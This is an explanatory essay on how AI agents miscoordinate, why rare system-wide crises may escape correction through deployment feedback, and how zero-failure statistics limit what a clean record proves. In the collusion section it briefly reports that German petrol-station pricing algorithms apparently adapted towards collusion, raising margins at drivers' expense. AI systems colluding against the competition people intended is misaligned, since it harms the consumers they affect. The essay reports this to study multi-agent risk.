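# Rare, high-stakes interactions between AI agents and the limits of learning from deployment

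## How AI agents miscoordinate and how deployment corrects them

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model picks an action, such as running a search or filling in a form, receives the result, and picks the next action until the task is done. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey that supplies much of this subject's vocabulary, reserves the term for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but notes that the line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is not always clear. The tasks are mostly routine, and the examples in Solomon's *When AI agents interact* (2026) include booking appointments, checking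 stock and drafting emails.

Once a firm uses an agent, some of its suppliers and customers will too, and the agents will start to deal with each other. Until recently, engineers had to write custom code for each pairing. Agent2Agent, or A2A, a standard that Google launched in April 2025, removes much of that work. An agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and hand over tasks with no person in between. By April 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which then hosted the project, counted more than 150 supporting organisations. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, passes long-running jobs to agents inside apps, and how shopping agents deal with merchants' agents over prices and orders. These accounts come from the bodies that promote the standard, and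 an organisation can support a standard without using it much. Still, some agents now deal with others that their developers may never have tested them with. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test today's systems in isolation.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' goals align.

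Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same or nearly the same aims to fit their actions together. Agents have the same aims if they prefer the same outcome, as relay teammates do when they care only about whether their team wins. Two runners competing for one gold medal have different aims, because each prefers a different winner. People seldom share aims completely, but AI agents can, because one owner can give several of them an identical goal. Agents with different owners can also come close. For example, two self-driving cars on the same road would both lose far more in a collision than either could gain by pushing ahead. The size of the failure is the gap between what the agents achieved and the best they could have achieved together.

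In a conflict, the agents' aims differ at least in part, and they end up with a result even though another would have been better for one of them and no worse for the others. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This helps the user and makes things worse for everyone else, though nobody has misunderstood anything.

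Agents collude when they cooperate where people wanted them to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and economists found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted towards collusion, at drivers' expense.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A clearer message format can fix a misunderstanding, but it would only help the restaurant assistant make its reservations faster. Every party to a miscoordination wants it gone, so it is the kind of failure that ordinary debugging is most likely to remove.

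### Conventions and first encounters

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep to their own left or their own right. They pass safely and score 1 each if they make the same choice, but crash and score 0 each if they don't. The game has two best outcomes, both left and both right, and its rules don't favour either. Drivers who each toss a coin to choose will crash half the time, even if both are skilled. A convention is a shared habit that settles such a choice. It works because everyone follows it, though another habit would have worked equally well.

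This makes cooperation harder to engineer than competition. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, there is in principle a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, so a designer can perfect a player without knowing whom it will face. Keeping right on the road offers no such guarantee, because whether it is safe or disastrous depends on what the other driver does. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, draws the general lesson for organisations that a system of individually safe and reliable agents is not necessarily safe and reliable.

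People usually solve the problem by practising together, talking, or obeying an existing law. In zero-shot coordination, an agent must coordinate with a partner it never met in training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal version in which developers train their agents separately and then pair them without prior communication or retraining. The developers may agree in advance on general principles of training, but on nothing specific to the task.

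The usual alternative is self-play, in which an agent trains alongside copies of itself. Self-play can produce excellent teamwork that relies on a private convention, so it fails when an agent is paired with a partner trained elsewhere. Identical partners can also fail to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo robotaxis at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Yielding works well with assertive human drivers, but the cars get stuck when both yield.

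Hammond and colleagues tested the driving problem in a small experiment in which two AI drivers on a two-lane road had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle coming up behind them. The team fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, by training each further on a narrow set of examples. One version learned American rules, under which drivers yield to the right, and the other learned Indian rules, which the experimenters set up as yielding to the left. The training examples were questions and answers about lanes and yielding, written by GPT-4 and checked by people. In each run, a separate model, GPT-4 Vision, described a simulated road scene to both drivers, and each driver answered with a simple action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". A run failed if the two actions conflicted and blocked the emergency vehicle.

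| Pair of drivers | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecialised GPT-3.5 models | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| One trained on US rules, one on Indian rules | 40 | 31 | 77.5% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only forty runs. But it is hard to say how much of it came from the clash of conventions and how much from the fine-tuning itself, because Hammond and colleagues report no runs in which two drivers trained on the *same* country's rules met each other. They also warn that the set-up is simple, while real vehicles have complex sensors and continuous controls. GPT-3.5 is also an old model by now. The experiment is best read as an early demonstration that two drivers can each follow a sensible rule and still leave the ambulance stuck behind them, not as an estimate of how often real cars would do this.

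### The correction loop

Most miscoordination is more mundane than a blocked ambulance, and is the kind of failure developers are good at removing. Suppose a traveller's assistant asks a hotel's booking agent for a room on 4 March, and writes the date the American way, as 03/04. The hotel's agent expects the day first and books 3 April, even though both agents had the same goal.

1. *The failure occurs.* It will occur a lot. On 132 days of the year, about 36% of them, the two formats give different but equally valid dates. On another 221 days the hotel's agent finds a month number above twelve and can return an error. On the remaining twelve, such as 5 May, the mistake does no harm.
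2. *Somebody notices.* The traveller arrives on 4 March, finds no room and complains. So do many others.
3. *The developers trace the cause.* One wrong booking could have any number of explanations. A few hundred show a pattern, because every wrong date falls within the first twelve days of a month, and the message logs confirm the suspicion.
4. *They fix it.* The assistant now spells out the month, or both companies adopt a format that puts the year first.
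5. *They deploy the fix.* The new version replaces the old one wherever it runs, and the complaints stop, which is also how the developers find out that they had the right cause.

Deployment feedback is what developers learn in this way from a system's real-world use and build into its next version. It depends on corrective data, which are observed failures or near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) that somebody understands well enough to change the system. The traveller's complaint is not corrective data until a developer has worked out what it means.

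Anthropic's account of its Research feature documents a loop of this kind. A lead agent splits a question into parts and hands them to subagents that search at the same time. In early versions, the lead agent could give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers recreated the situation in simulation, watched the agents step by step, and changed the prompts so that each subagent receives an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

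Other faults appeared only in use. Users reported that the agents missed obvious information, and the engineers could not see why until they added full tracing of what the agents did in production. They also had to release changes gradually, keeping old and new versions running side by side, because an update can break an agent that is halfway through a job. Anthropic's post describes how the loop works but gives no failure rates from before and after these repairs, so readers can't tell from it how much the loop helped. Anthropic also had an advantage over the hotel and the traveller's assistant because it owned every agent involved and could read all the logs.

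That advantage counts for most at the third step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave language models the transcripts of failed multi-agent tasks and asked which step had caused the failure. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models they tried, named the right agent in 67% of the shorter transcripts and 82% of the longer ones. It found the exact step in only 51% and 36%. (Not all of these failures are miscoordination, since sometimes one agent simply gets a fact wrong.)

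Some of those misses may be due to the transcripts, which record what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined the same 184 failures and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. On a new collection with complete records, their automated method found the decisive step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when they hid the inputs and the description of the system. When two companies' agents fail together, each company may have full logs for its own agent but only the messages of the other, and so have similar difficulty finding the cause.

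Despite these problems, the loop still works for date formats. When a failure does little harm and recurs daily, developers can guess wrong about the cause several times before they fix it. They can also start from a small sample. Anthropic began with about 20 test queries, and says that early in development a single prompt change might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%.

### What more capable models may fix

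Hammond and colleagues are less worried about miscoordination than about the other two failures, conflict and collusion. They think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will tend to be addressed as AI systems improve in general, and especially as they get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though it may still pose risks in the near term. They do not extend this expectation to conflict and collusion, where the agents' aims work against the result people want and more capable agents may pursue those aims with worse results.

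They reason that if agents want the same thing and can talk, one of them can announce what it will do and the rest can fit in. The leader gains nothing by lying, nor do the others by departing from the plan. Two drivers who can talk by radio, for example, don't need a convention about which side to drive on. Communication is a reason for optimism separate from the correction loop, since an agent that asks "do you mean 4 March or 3 April?" avoids the failure before any developer hears of it. The two also reinforce each other, because developers who have seen what happens when agents don't ask can train the next version to ask.

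Later evidence gives less support to the first ground. Hayler and colleagues tested models up to the generation of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found that greater capability does not reliably improve zero-shot coordination. However, their main tests restrict what partners can tell each other, so the results apply to agents that cannot communicate freely, which Hammond and colleagues had already treated as a separate case.

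Under "Limited Interactions", Hammond and colleagues consider agents with little or no shared history to learn from. Such agents need another way to exchange information. They can communicate or follow a common signal, as drivers follow a traffic light. Hammond and colleagues expect better language models to reduce the number of settings where this is impossible, but they think agents could still fail where communication takes too many resources or decisions must be made in a split second. They add that agents have to know when there is something to coordinate and what it is, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation. The hotel's agent had no reason to ask about a date that looked valid, and its developers had no reason to look into it until a run of complaints came in. A crisis that comes once in several years may give developers no such run of complaints to learn from.

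## The argument that rare crises escape correction

Suppose a flood closes two of a city's five bridges. An ambulance service, a bus company and several delivery firms all use AI agents to route their vehicles, and they all want traffic to keep moving. On an ordinary day, when one bridge shuts for repairs, each agent sends its vehicles to the next bridge along, and this works. During the flood, every agent picks the same one of the three open bridges, and soon nothing can cross it, including ambulances. A flood like this might come once in five years, whereas the hotel booking with the wrong date did little harm and recurred daily until somebody fixed the cause.

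The argument that such cases escape correction has four premises:

1. Correction needs failures or warnings that developers can observe and understand, and that people can survive.
2. Some situations in which agents must coordinate arise too seldom to supply these before the first severe case.
3. That first severe case may do harm that nobody can undo.
4. Developers cannot rely on competence gained in routine interaction to carry over to such situations.

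The conclusion is that deployment feedback alone is not enough for these situations, though it may still help a great deal.

The argument depends on every premise. If the first severe case did only repairable harm, the correction loop would start late, but it would still start. After one afternoon of jammed traffic, the developers would teach the agents to spread their vehicles over all the open bridges. If routine competence did carry over, the agents would handle even their first flood, and its rarity wouldn't matter. People who trust trial and error mostly dispute the fourth premise, that routine competence doesn't carry over. In the flood, the agents' skill at finding the next bridge quickly causes the jam, but one invented example can't show how common that is.

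### Where the argument comes from

Two essays on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims people want them to have, contain most of these ideas. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) observes that most technical fields progress by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He thinks humanity probably survives advanced AI if this process works for alignment, so he looks for ways it could fail.

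In one of his examples, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves but the customers are no better off. In another, leaded petrol makes engines run more smoothly, and its harm becomes visible only after decades of large-scale use. He also imagines a medieval lord who watches a stranger mix gunpowder. An adviser could warn that the powder will explode, but the lord knows too little to tell this warning from a false one. These cases support the first premise because they show that a failure can stay hidden, appear too late, or go unrecognized by the person looking at it.

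The third and fourth premises resemble points in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but if that try fails, nobody will be left to learn from it. He adds that developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and marking them as mistakes. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that the training still works in dangerous ones, where some problems may appear for the first time.

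Both essays make a wider claim than the coordination argument. They concern whether an AI system's own aims are acceptable, and Yudkowsky writes about systems far more intelligent than people. The routing agents have harmless aims and need not be especially intelligent. The coordination argument therefore doesn't depend on deception, superintelligence or extinction, and a reader who rejects Yudkowsky's forecast can still accept it.

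But the narrower argument is also somewhat weaker than the original. No one could learn from Yudkowsky's catastrophe afterward, whereas the developers of the routing agents can learn from one flood and prepare for the next, though too late for the patients in the ambulances.

### Four kinds of rarity

A situation can be rare for quite different reasons, and the difference determines whether more use of the agents will make it less rare.

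| Kind of rarity | Example | What makes it more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger | A flood closes two bridges | More places where the agents work |
| First meeting of two systems | Two firms' agents deal with each other for the first time | More systems, and more new versions of them |
| Rare combination of ordinary conditions | A delay in one program coincides with a clean-up by another | More occasions on which the programs must coordinate |
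| One-off decision | The agents of two merging banks move every account to a single system | Nothing, since it happens once |

First meetings between AI agents are already happening, mostly at low stakes. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* (2026) describes a New York dinner for technology founders and investors, during which 14 of their agents met in an online chatroom. The organiser's agent asked the others to introduce themselves and state an "ask" (a request for help) and a "give" (an offer of help). Some took "ask" to mean a question and posed one. The mistake did no harm, and anyone reading the transcript could see it.

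Taken together, first meetings between agents are common. If 150 organisations each ran one agent, there would be 11,175 possible pairs. If each organisation then released a new version twice a year, every release would create 149 new pairings, or nearly 45,000 a year in total. Developers can learn general lessons from so many first meetings, but they can't count on any particular pair having met before the day when a failure between them would be severe.

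The merging banks, by contrast, can rehearse the move on copies of the accounts as often as they like, even though the real move happens only once. Some events that are rare in deployment can therefore be practiced beforehand.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A rare combination of ordinary conditions is harder to picture in advance, because nothing unusual has to happen outside the system. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had such a case on 19 and 20 October 2025. The programs involved were conventional automation, not AI agents, but they had the same goal and failed to coordinate their actions.

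AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the sequence of events. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service, and other computers find it by looking up its internet addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for where to send traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put these plans into effect, so the work continues if one copy fails.

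1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and began to work through a list of addresses. Unusually long delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Another Enactor picked up one of these and quickly applied it to the whole list.
3. The faster Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had made its check only once, at the start, and the answer was now out of date.
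5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in force. The address entry went blank, and the system was left in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

Delays and clean-ups are routine, and the extra Enactors were meant to make the system more reliable. The outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers found the source within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 am.

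Another failure occurred during the recovery. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a short-term lease on each one, and many leases had run out while the database was unreachable. The software tried to renew them all at once, which took so long that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that it affected thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat.

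AWS had ample experience and tests. During Amazon's Prime Day sale three months earlier, DynamoDB handled tens of trillions of calls from Amazon's own businesses, with a peak of 151 million a second (AWS, 2025). AWS also ran more than 6,800 experiments, in which engineers introduce faults on purpose, to check that the shopping site would stay up. The relevant figure, however, is the number of demands, meaning occasions on which the agents must coordinate and can succeed or fail. A customer's request to the database was not a demand in this sense, because the Enactors had to coordinate only when their updates overlapped.

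There may have been earlier near misses, in which a slow Enactor overwrote a newer plan but no clean-up ran at the same moment. The next plan would probably have corrected the error before anyone noticed. AWS mentions no near misses of this kind, but they would have left little trace.

The outage is good evidence for the second premise but poor evidence for the third. The damage was large, but AWS could restore the service, and correction then worked well. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, committed to fixing the flaw before restarting them, and planned new tests of the recovery process. One severe case was enough to learn from because the engineers could reconstruct it and the service survived.

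### Does scale make rare events frequent?

The most serious objection to the second premise is that rare events happen often in a heavily used system. The software-business blog A Smart Bear calculates that if a server fails about once in three years, a company with 1,000 servers will see a failure nearly every day.

James Hamilton, an Amazon engineer, makes the case with a more expensive example on his blog, Perspectives (2017). A large US airline lost power at a data centre the previous summer, cancelled 1,000 flights that day and 865 more over the next two, and lost about $100 million in revenue. According to Hamilton, the equipment that switches the data centre to its backup generators detected a voltage fault that looked like a short circuit inside the building. It kept the generators disconnected to protect them, and the batteries ran out within minutes.

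Hamilton guesses that the airline had never seen this fault before. He had seen it twice himself, both times because a car had knocked a street light onto the power lines, and he writes that "rare events happen dangerously frequently at scale". His employer, which operated at the largest scale, had enough data centres to make a custom repair worthwhile. Years before the fault cost the airline $100 million, it replaced the control software with a version that doesn't lock the generators out.

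For many failures between agents, this objection is right. Suppose agents in a city have a million exchanges a day, and one in 10,000 fails in a particular way. Developers will then see the failure 100 times a day. Such a failure is rare per interaction but frequent in total, so the correction loop can deal with it as it dealt with the hotel dates. The flood, by contrast, is a rare system-wide event that affects many agents at once and doesn't become more frequent as their exchanges multiply.

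| Exchanges a day in the city | Failures a day, at 1 in 10,000 | City-wide crises a year, at one in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.2 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.2 |

When the crisis does come, a large deployment produces plenty of data. At the ordinary rate of a million exchanges a day, six hours would yield 250,000 exchanges. But all of them would come from one flood, and the developers would have needed them before it began.

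A particular version of an agent will probably never encounter a crisis. If crises come independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*). With *λ* = 0.2 and half a year of use, the chance is 9.5%. Half a year is a realistic lifetime for a model in a consumer product. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had removed it from ChatGPT by 13 February 2026, according to the company's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Other companies could still build on the model after that, so some agents will have used it for longer. Two years of use would raise the chance to 33%.

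Developers keep their notes and tests from one version to the next, and over ten years a developer in this city has an 86% chance of seeing at least one crisis. But by then the agents on both sides will have changed many times, so a lesson about how two old versions blocked each other may not apply to the new ones.

A better version of the objection counts places instead of exchanges. The airline could have carried more passengers without more street lights falling on its power lines. Hamilton met the fault twice because his employer ran many data centres, each with its own power supply and nearby traffic. Similarly, a company whose agents work in 50 cities would meet ten city-wide crises a year, provided that the crises are independent of one another. This weakens the second premise for large operators. The reply has to rely on the fourth premise, because a flood in one city prepares the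 agents for a blackout in another only if what they learn carries over. In addition, a crisis that strikes every city at once, as the failure of a shared service might, is still a single event however many cities there are.

AWS's history fits the claim that major events need not multiply with traffic, but can't establish it. AWS publishes a summary whenever a problem has "broad and significant customer impact", and its list holds nine for the years 2017 to 2025, an average of one a year. Over the same period, DynamoDB's peak load on Prime Day rose nearly twelvefold from the 12.9 million requests a second that AWS reported in 2017. Major outages may have little to do with the number of requests. Or growth may have created new dangers about as fast as engineers removed old ones, in which case the flat count is a success for correction. Two of the 18 summaries on the full list, which goes back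 to 2011, have DynamoDB in their titles, and those two are ten years apart.

### Learning from the few cases that occur

A rare event can also be in a company's data without improving the system. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, examine driving models trained on ordinary traffic. At each step, training uses a batch of examples to estimate which change would most improve the model. The variance of this estimate measures how much it differs from batch to batch. Liu and Feng prove that if one example in 10^*r* is safety-critical, the variance is at least 10^*r* times what it would be if the estimate ignored the ordinary examples. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

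The proof assumes that ordinary examples pull the model in no particular direction on average, but that each pulls about as hard as a critical one. Their noise therefore obscures the useful signal. Liu and Feng say that these conditions simplify the theory and need not hold strictly in practice. They also point out that as a vehicle becomes safer, it produces fewer of the events from which it could learn to improve further.

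The result applies to automatic training on unsorted data, not to engineers with an incident report, who can learn a great deal from one case, as those at AWS did. It also suggests picking out the critical examples and training on those. Another remedy on Liu and Feng's list is a model that generalises and reasons well enough to learn from few examples, as people do when they learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Such a model would show that the fourth premise is false, at least for driving.

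Developers can get more critical examples by counting near misses as well as crashes. University of Michigan Engineering reports that simulation data combining the two improved the safety performance of a self-driving vehicle by 90%. This weakens the second premise wherever near misses are much more common than disasters and somebody can recognise them. They are fairly easy to recognise on the road, where two cars that pass within inches of each other have plainly had one. They are harder to recognise among the routing agents. If the agents all chose the same bridge on a quiet Sunday, traffic would flow as usual and nobody would have a reason to look at the logs.

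## What a failure-free record shows about rare failures

Suppose the routing agents' logs cover years of bridges closing for repairs and reopening, with no case of the agents getting in one another's way. Their owners might offer this failure-free record, a count of demands met without failure, as evidence that the agents would also cope with a flood. The strength of this evidence depends on how many demands the record contains and how closely they resemble a flood.

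### The zero-failure bound

Say the agents fail on any one demand with probability *p*, and the demands are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance of *n* clean demands in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were high, a long clean run would take a great deal of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, and rule out every value of *p* that would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. The highest value left solves the equation

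(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* demands without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

This requirement is easy to meet for everyday failures. Three million failure-free demands show a failure rate below one in a million, and a city with a million exchanges a day has that many in three days. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that 4,602 failure-free demands show a failure rate below one in a thousand at 99% confidence.

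It takes 29 crises, all handled well, to show with 95% confidence that agents fail in fewer than one crisis in ten. Agents that failed in one crisis in ten would have a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of handling all 29 well. Collecting that record would take 29 years if there were one crisis a year, and 145 years for a flood that happens once every five years. If agents handle one crisis badly, the number needed rises to 46.

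| Crises, all handled well | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Agents that have handled five crises without failing may be excellent, and the shortness of their record isn't evidence that they are dangerous. But agents that fail in four crises out of ten would also get through five without failing about 8% of the time, so the record isn't enough to distinguish the two with much confidence.

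The 250,000 exchanges in a six-hour flood aren't independent, so together they count as one demand. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) similarly count a whole flight as one demand on an aircraft's software, and they note in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* that software failures close together in time usually depend on one another.

### From a clean past to a clean future

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone built AI agents. Around 1990, safety rules for civil aircraft required some critical equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years), and manufacturers had begun putting software in that equipment. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could know, before a system entered service, that its software met such a requirement.

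Their best-known result concerns what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate *λ* and treats every value as equally plausible. The chance of *t* hours without failure is e^(−*λt*), so after *t* clean hours the assessor gives each value of *λ* a weight proportional to e^(−*λt*). Averaging over those weights, the chance of another *s* clean hours comes out as

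*t* / (*t* + *s*)

Judging by its record alone, a system that has run for ten years without failure has an even chance of running for another ten, and the same holds for any other length of time. To be 90% sure that the coming year will be free of failures, an assessor would need nine clean years, and to be 99% sure, 99 of them. Counting crises instead of years gives similar results. After 29 clean crises, the chance that the next one also goes well is about 97%, but the chance that the next 29 all do is 51%.

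Littlewood and Strigini also examined other evidence, such as models of how reliability grows as engineers remove faults, and arguments from good engineering practice. Each kind became inadequate as the requirement became stricter. Together they supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They argued that engineers can't calculate the reliability even with backup versions of the software, because nobody can test whether the versions fail independently at such low rates.

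Later writers often said the 1993 article set a fixed limit, for instance that nobody can show a failure rate below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny this and say the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. They still think the basic message is valid, but they report that faster computers allow far more simulated testing, so the number of tests has become less of an obstacle. The doubts are then about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the results can detect every failure.

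Rarity also helps, because a system that is seldom needed has few chances to fail. The zero-failure bound does not account for this. Bertolino and Strigini compare three systems over their whole working lives.

| System | Demands in its lifetime | Failure rate per demand | Chance of no failure at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 94% |
| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners | 3.6 million | 1 in 10 million | 70% |
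| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 5% |

Crisis coordination resembles the nuclear case. If a city has one crisis a year, agents that fail in 1% of crises have about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without a failure, which many cities might accept. The city therefore doesn't need to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion, but showing even a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes 299 crises without a failure, and the city will have only ten in a decade.

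The operators of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, faced a similar gap in the early 1990s. The plan required the software that shuts down the reactor to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators accepted that figure based on the production process and a close analysis of the code. After licensing, engineers ran the software through extensive tests that mimicked real demands, which supported the figure at high confidence without thousands of real emergencies. Such testing requires knowing what an emergency looks like well enough to imitate one, and a flood among several firms' agents is much harder to imitate than a set of reactor sensor readings.

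### The miles that self-driving cars needed

The best-known use of the zero-failure bound concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

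That is the minimum, since it assumes perfect performance. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove itself about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove by test-driving that the cars were safe enough before releasing them.

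Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic still holds, but a fleet can now drive the 275 million miles in their example. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It had reported 220.6 million three months earlier, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in the first half of July. Most of these miles came from a commercial service, so Waymo collected most of the evidence after release, as the calculation implied a developer would have to.

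Passing 275 million miles doesn't settle the question about deaths. That figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and it is based on the average for all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas. Waymo reports no separate figure for deaths and says it has driven too little for a statistically significant one. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers on the same streets would have had about 58. These are Waymo's own figures, but they draw on crash reports filed with the US road safety regulator, and Waymo publishes the data for others to check.

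This is a success for learning from deployment, but it depends on serious crashes being rare per mile. Driving more miles within a city doesn't add evidence about city-wide crises in the same way.

### Updates wear out the record

The 271 million miles cover many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo pools them because the miles for any single version would be too few for firm conclusions. It judges whether a new release is safe with a separate set of tests that every release must pass. The pooled record gives a fair estimate of what the service has done for road safety so far, but treating it as evidence about the latest version requires assuming that updates haven't made the driving worse in some rare situation.

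In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) objects to mileage calculations because every software update and every change in conditions on the road may invalidate earlier experience. If Waymo released a new version every week and discarded the old record each time, it would have only the roughly 4 million miles its cars drive in a week. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that the rate is below 75 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit nearly 70 times the human average.

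Discarding the whole record after an update is too strict, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. But even a partial discount adds up when agents interact with one another. Ten families of agents, each built by a different developer on a different model, form 45 cross-family pairs. A pair may fail because of a mismatch that neither member has with any other partner, as the drivers trained on American and Indian rules did in Hammond and colleagues' experiment, so each pair needs its own record. If one pair needs three million failure-free demands, all 45 need 135 million, and the pairs that seldom interact will take the longest to reach their share.

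A new release of one family changes nine of these pairs. If every family releases twice a year, each pair changes four times a year. Suppose an assessor is generous and counts 90% of the old evidence after each change. With one crisis a year, a pair gains a quarter of a crisis between changes, and its total evidence approaches a ceiling:

0.25 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 crises

However many decades pass, the pair's record never amounts to more than the equivalent of two and a half crises without a failure, because old evidence goes out of date as fast as new evidence arrives. That record rules out only failure rates above 70%.

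One crisis can test many pairs of agent families at once, if agents from all of those families are working in the city that day. A crisis may also depend on interactions among three or more families, and ten families form 120 different groups of three. For example, vehicles from three firms might jam a bridge that vehicles from any two of them could cross easily.

### Routine demands drop out of the calculation

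Billions of clean routine exchanges do not tighten the zero-failure bound on the failure rate in a crisis, which depends only on how many crises the record is expected to contain. Let *q* be the share of demands that are crises, and *c* the failure rate within a crisis. The overall failure rate is then at least *q* × *c*. A clean record of *n* demands puts the overall rate below 3/*n*, so *c* is below 3/(*nq*), where *nq* is the expected number of crises among the *n* demands.

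If one demand in a million is a crisis, three million clean demands would normally include three crises, and the bound on *c* is 3/3, or 100%. A record that shows an overall failure rate below one in a million is then barely compatible with agents that fail in every crisis. If the record contained no crises, it would be no evidence of how agents handle them unless there were another reason to think that routine skill carries over.

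Bishop and colleagues state that their figure of 4,602 demands holds only if each situation turns up in testing as often as it will in use. The same condition applies to testing by deployment. Waymo's current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. A gap in the mix of situations that two firms' agents have met together may be harder to notice than missing snow, because it may not have a name.

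### Adding what the assessors already know

The calculations so far treat the record as the only evidence. Assessors also know how the system was built, how it performed in tests and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian methods combine this prior evidence with the operating record. The assessor uses the prior evidence to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, multiplies that probability by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the record, and rescales the results to total 100%.

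Bertolino and Strigini suggest a form of prior evidence that suits long or demanding service. Assessors can estimate the probability that a program has no relevant fault at all, rather than how often it fails. A program with no relevant faults won't fail no matter how many crises it handles, so if the assessors are 90% sure it has none, the chance of failure over any period is at most 10%.

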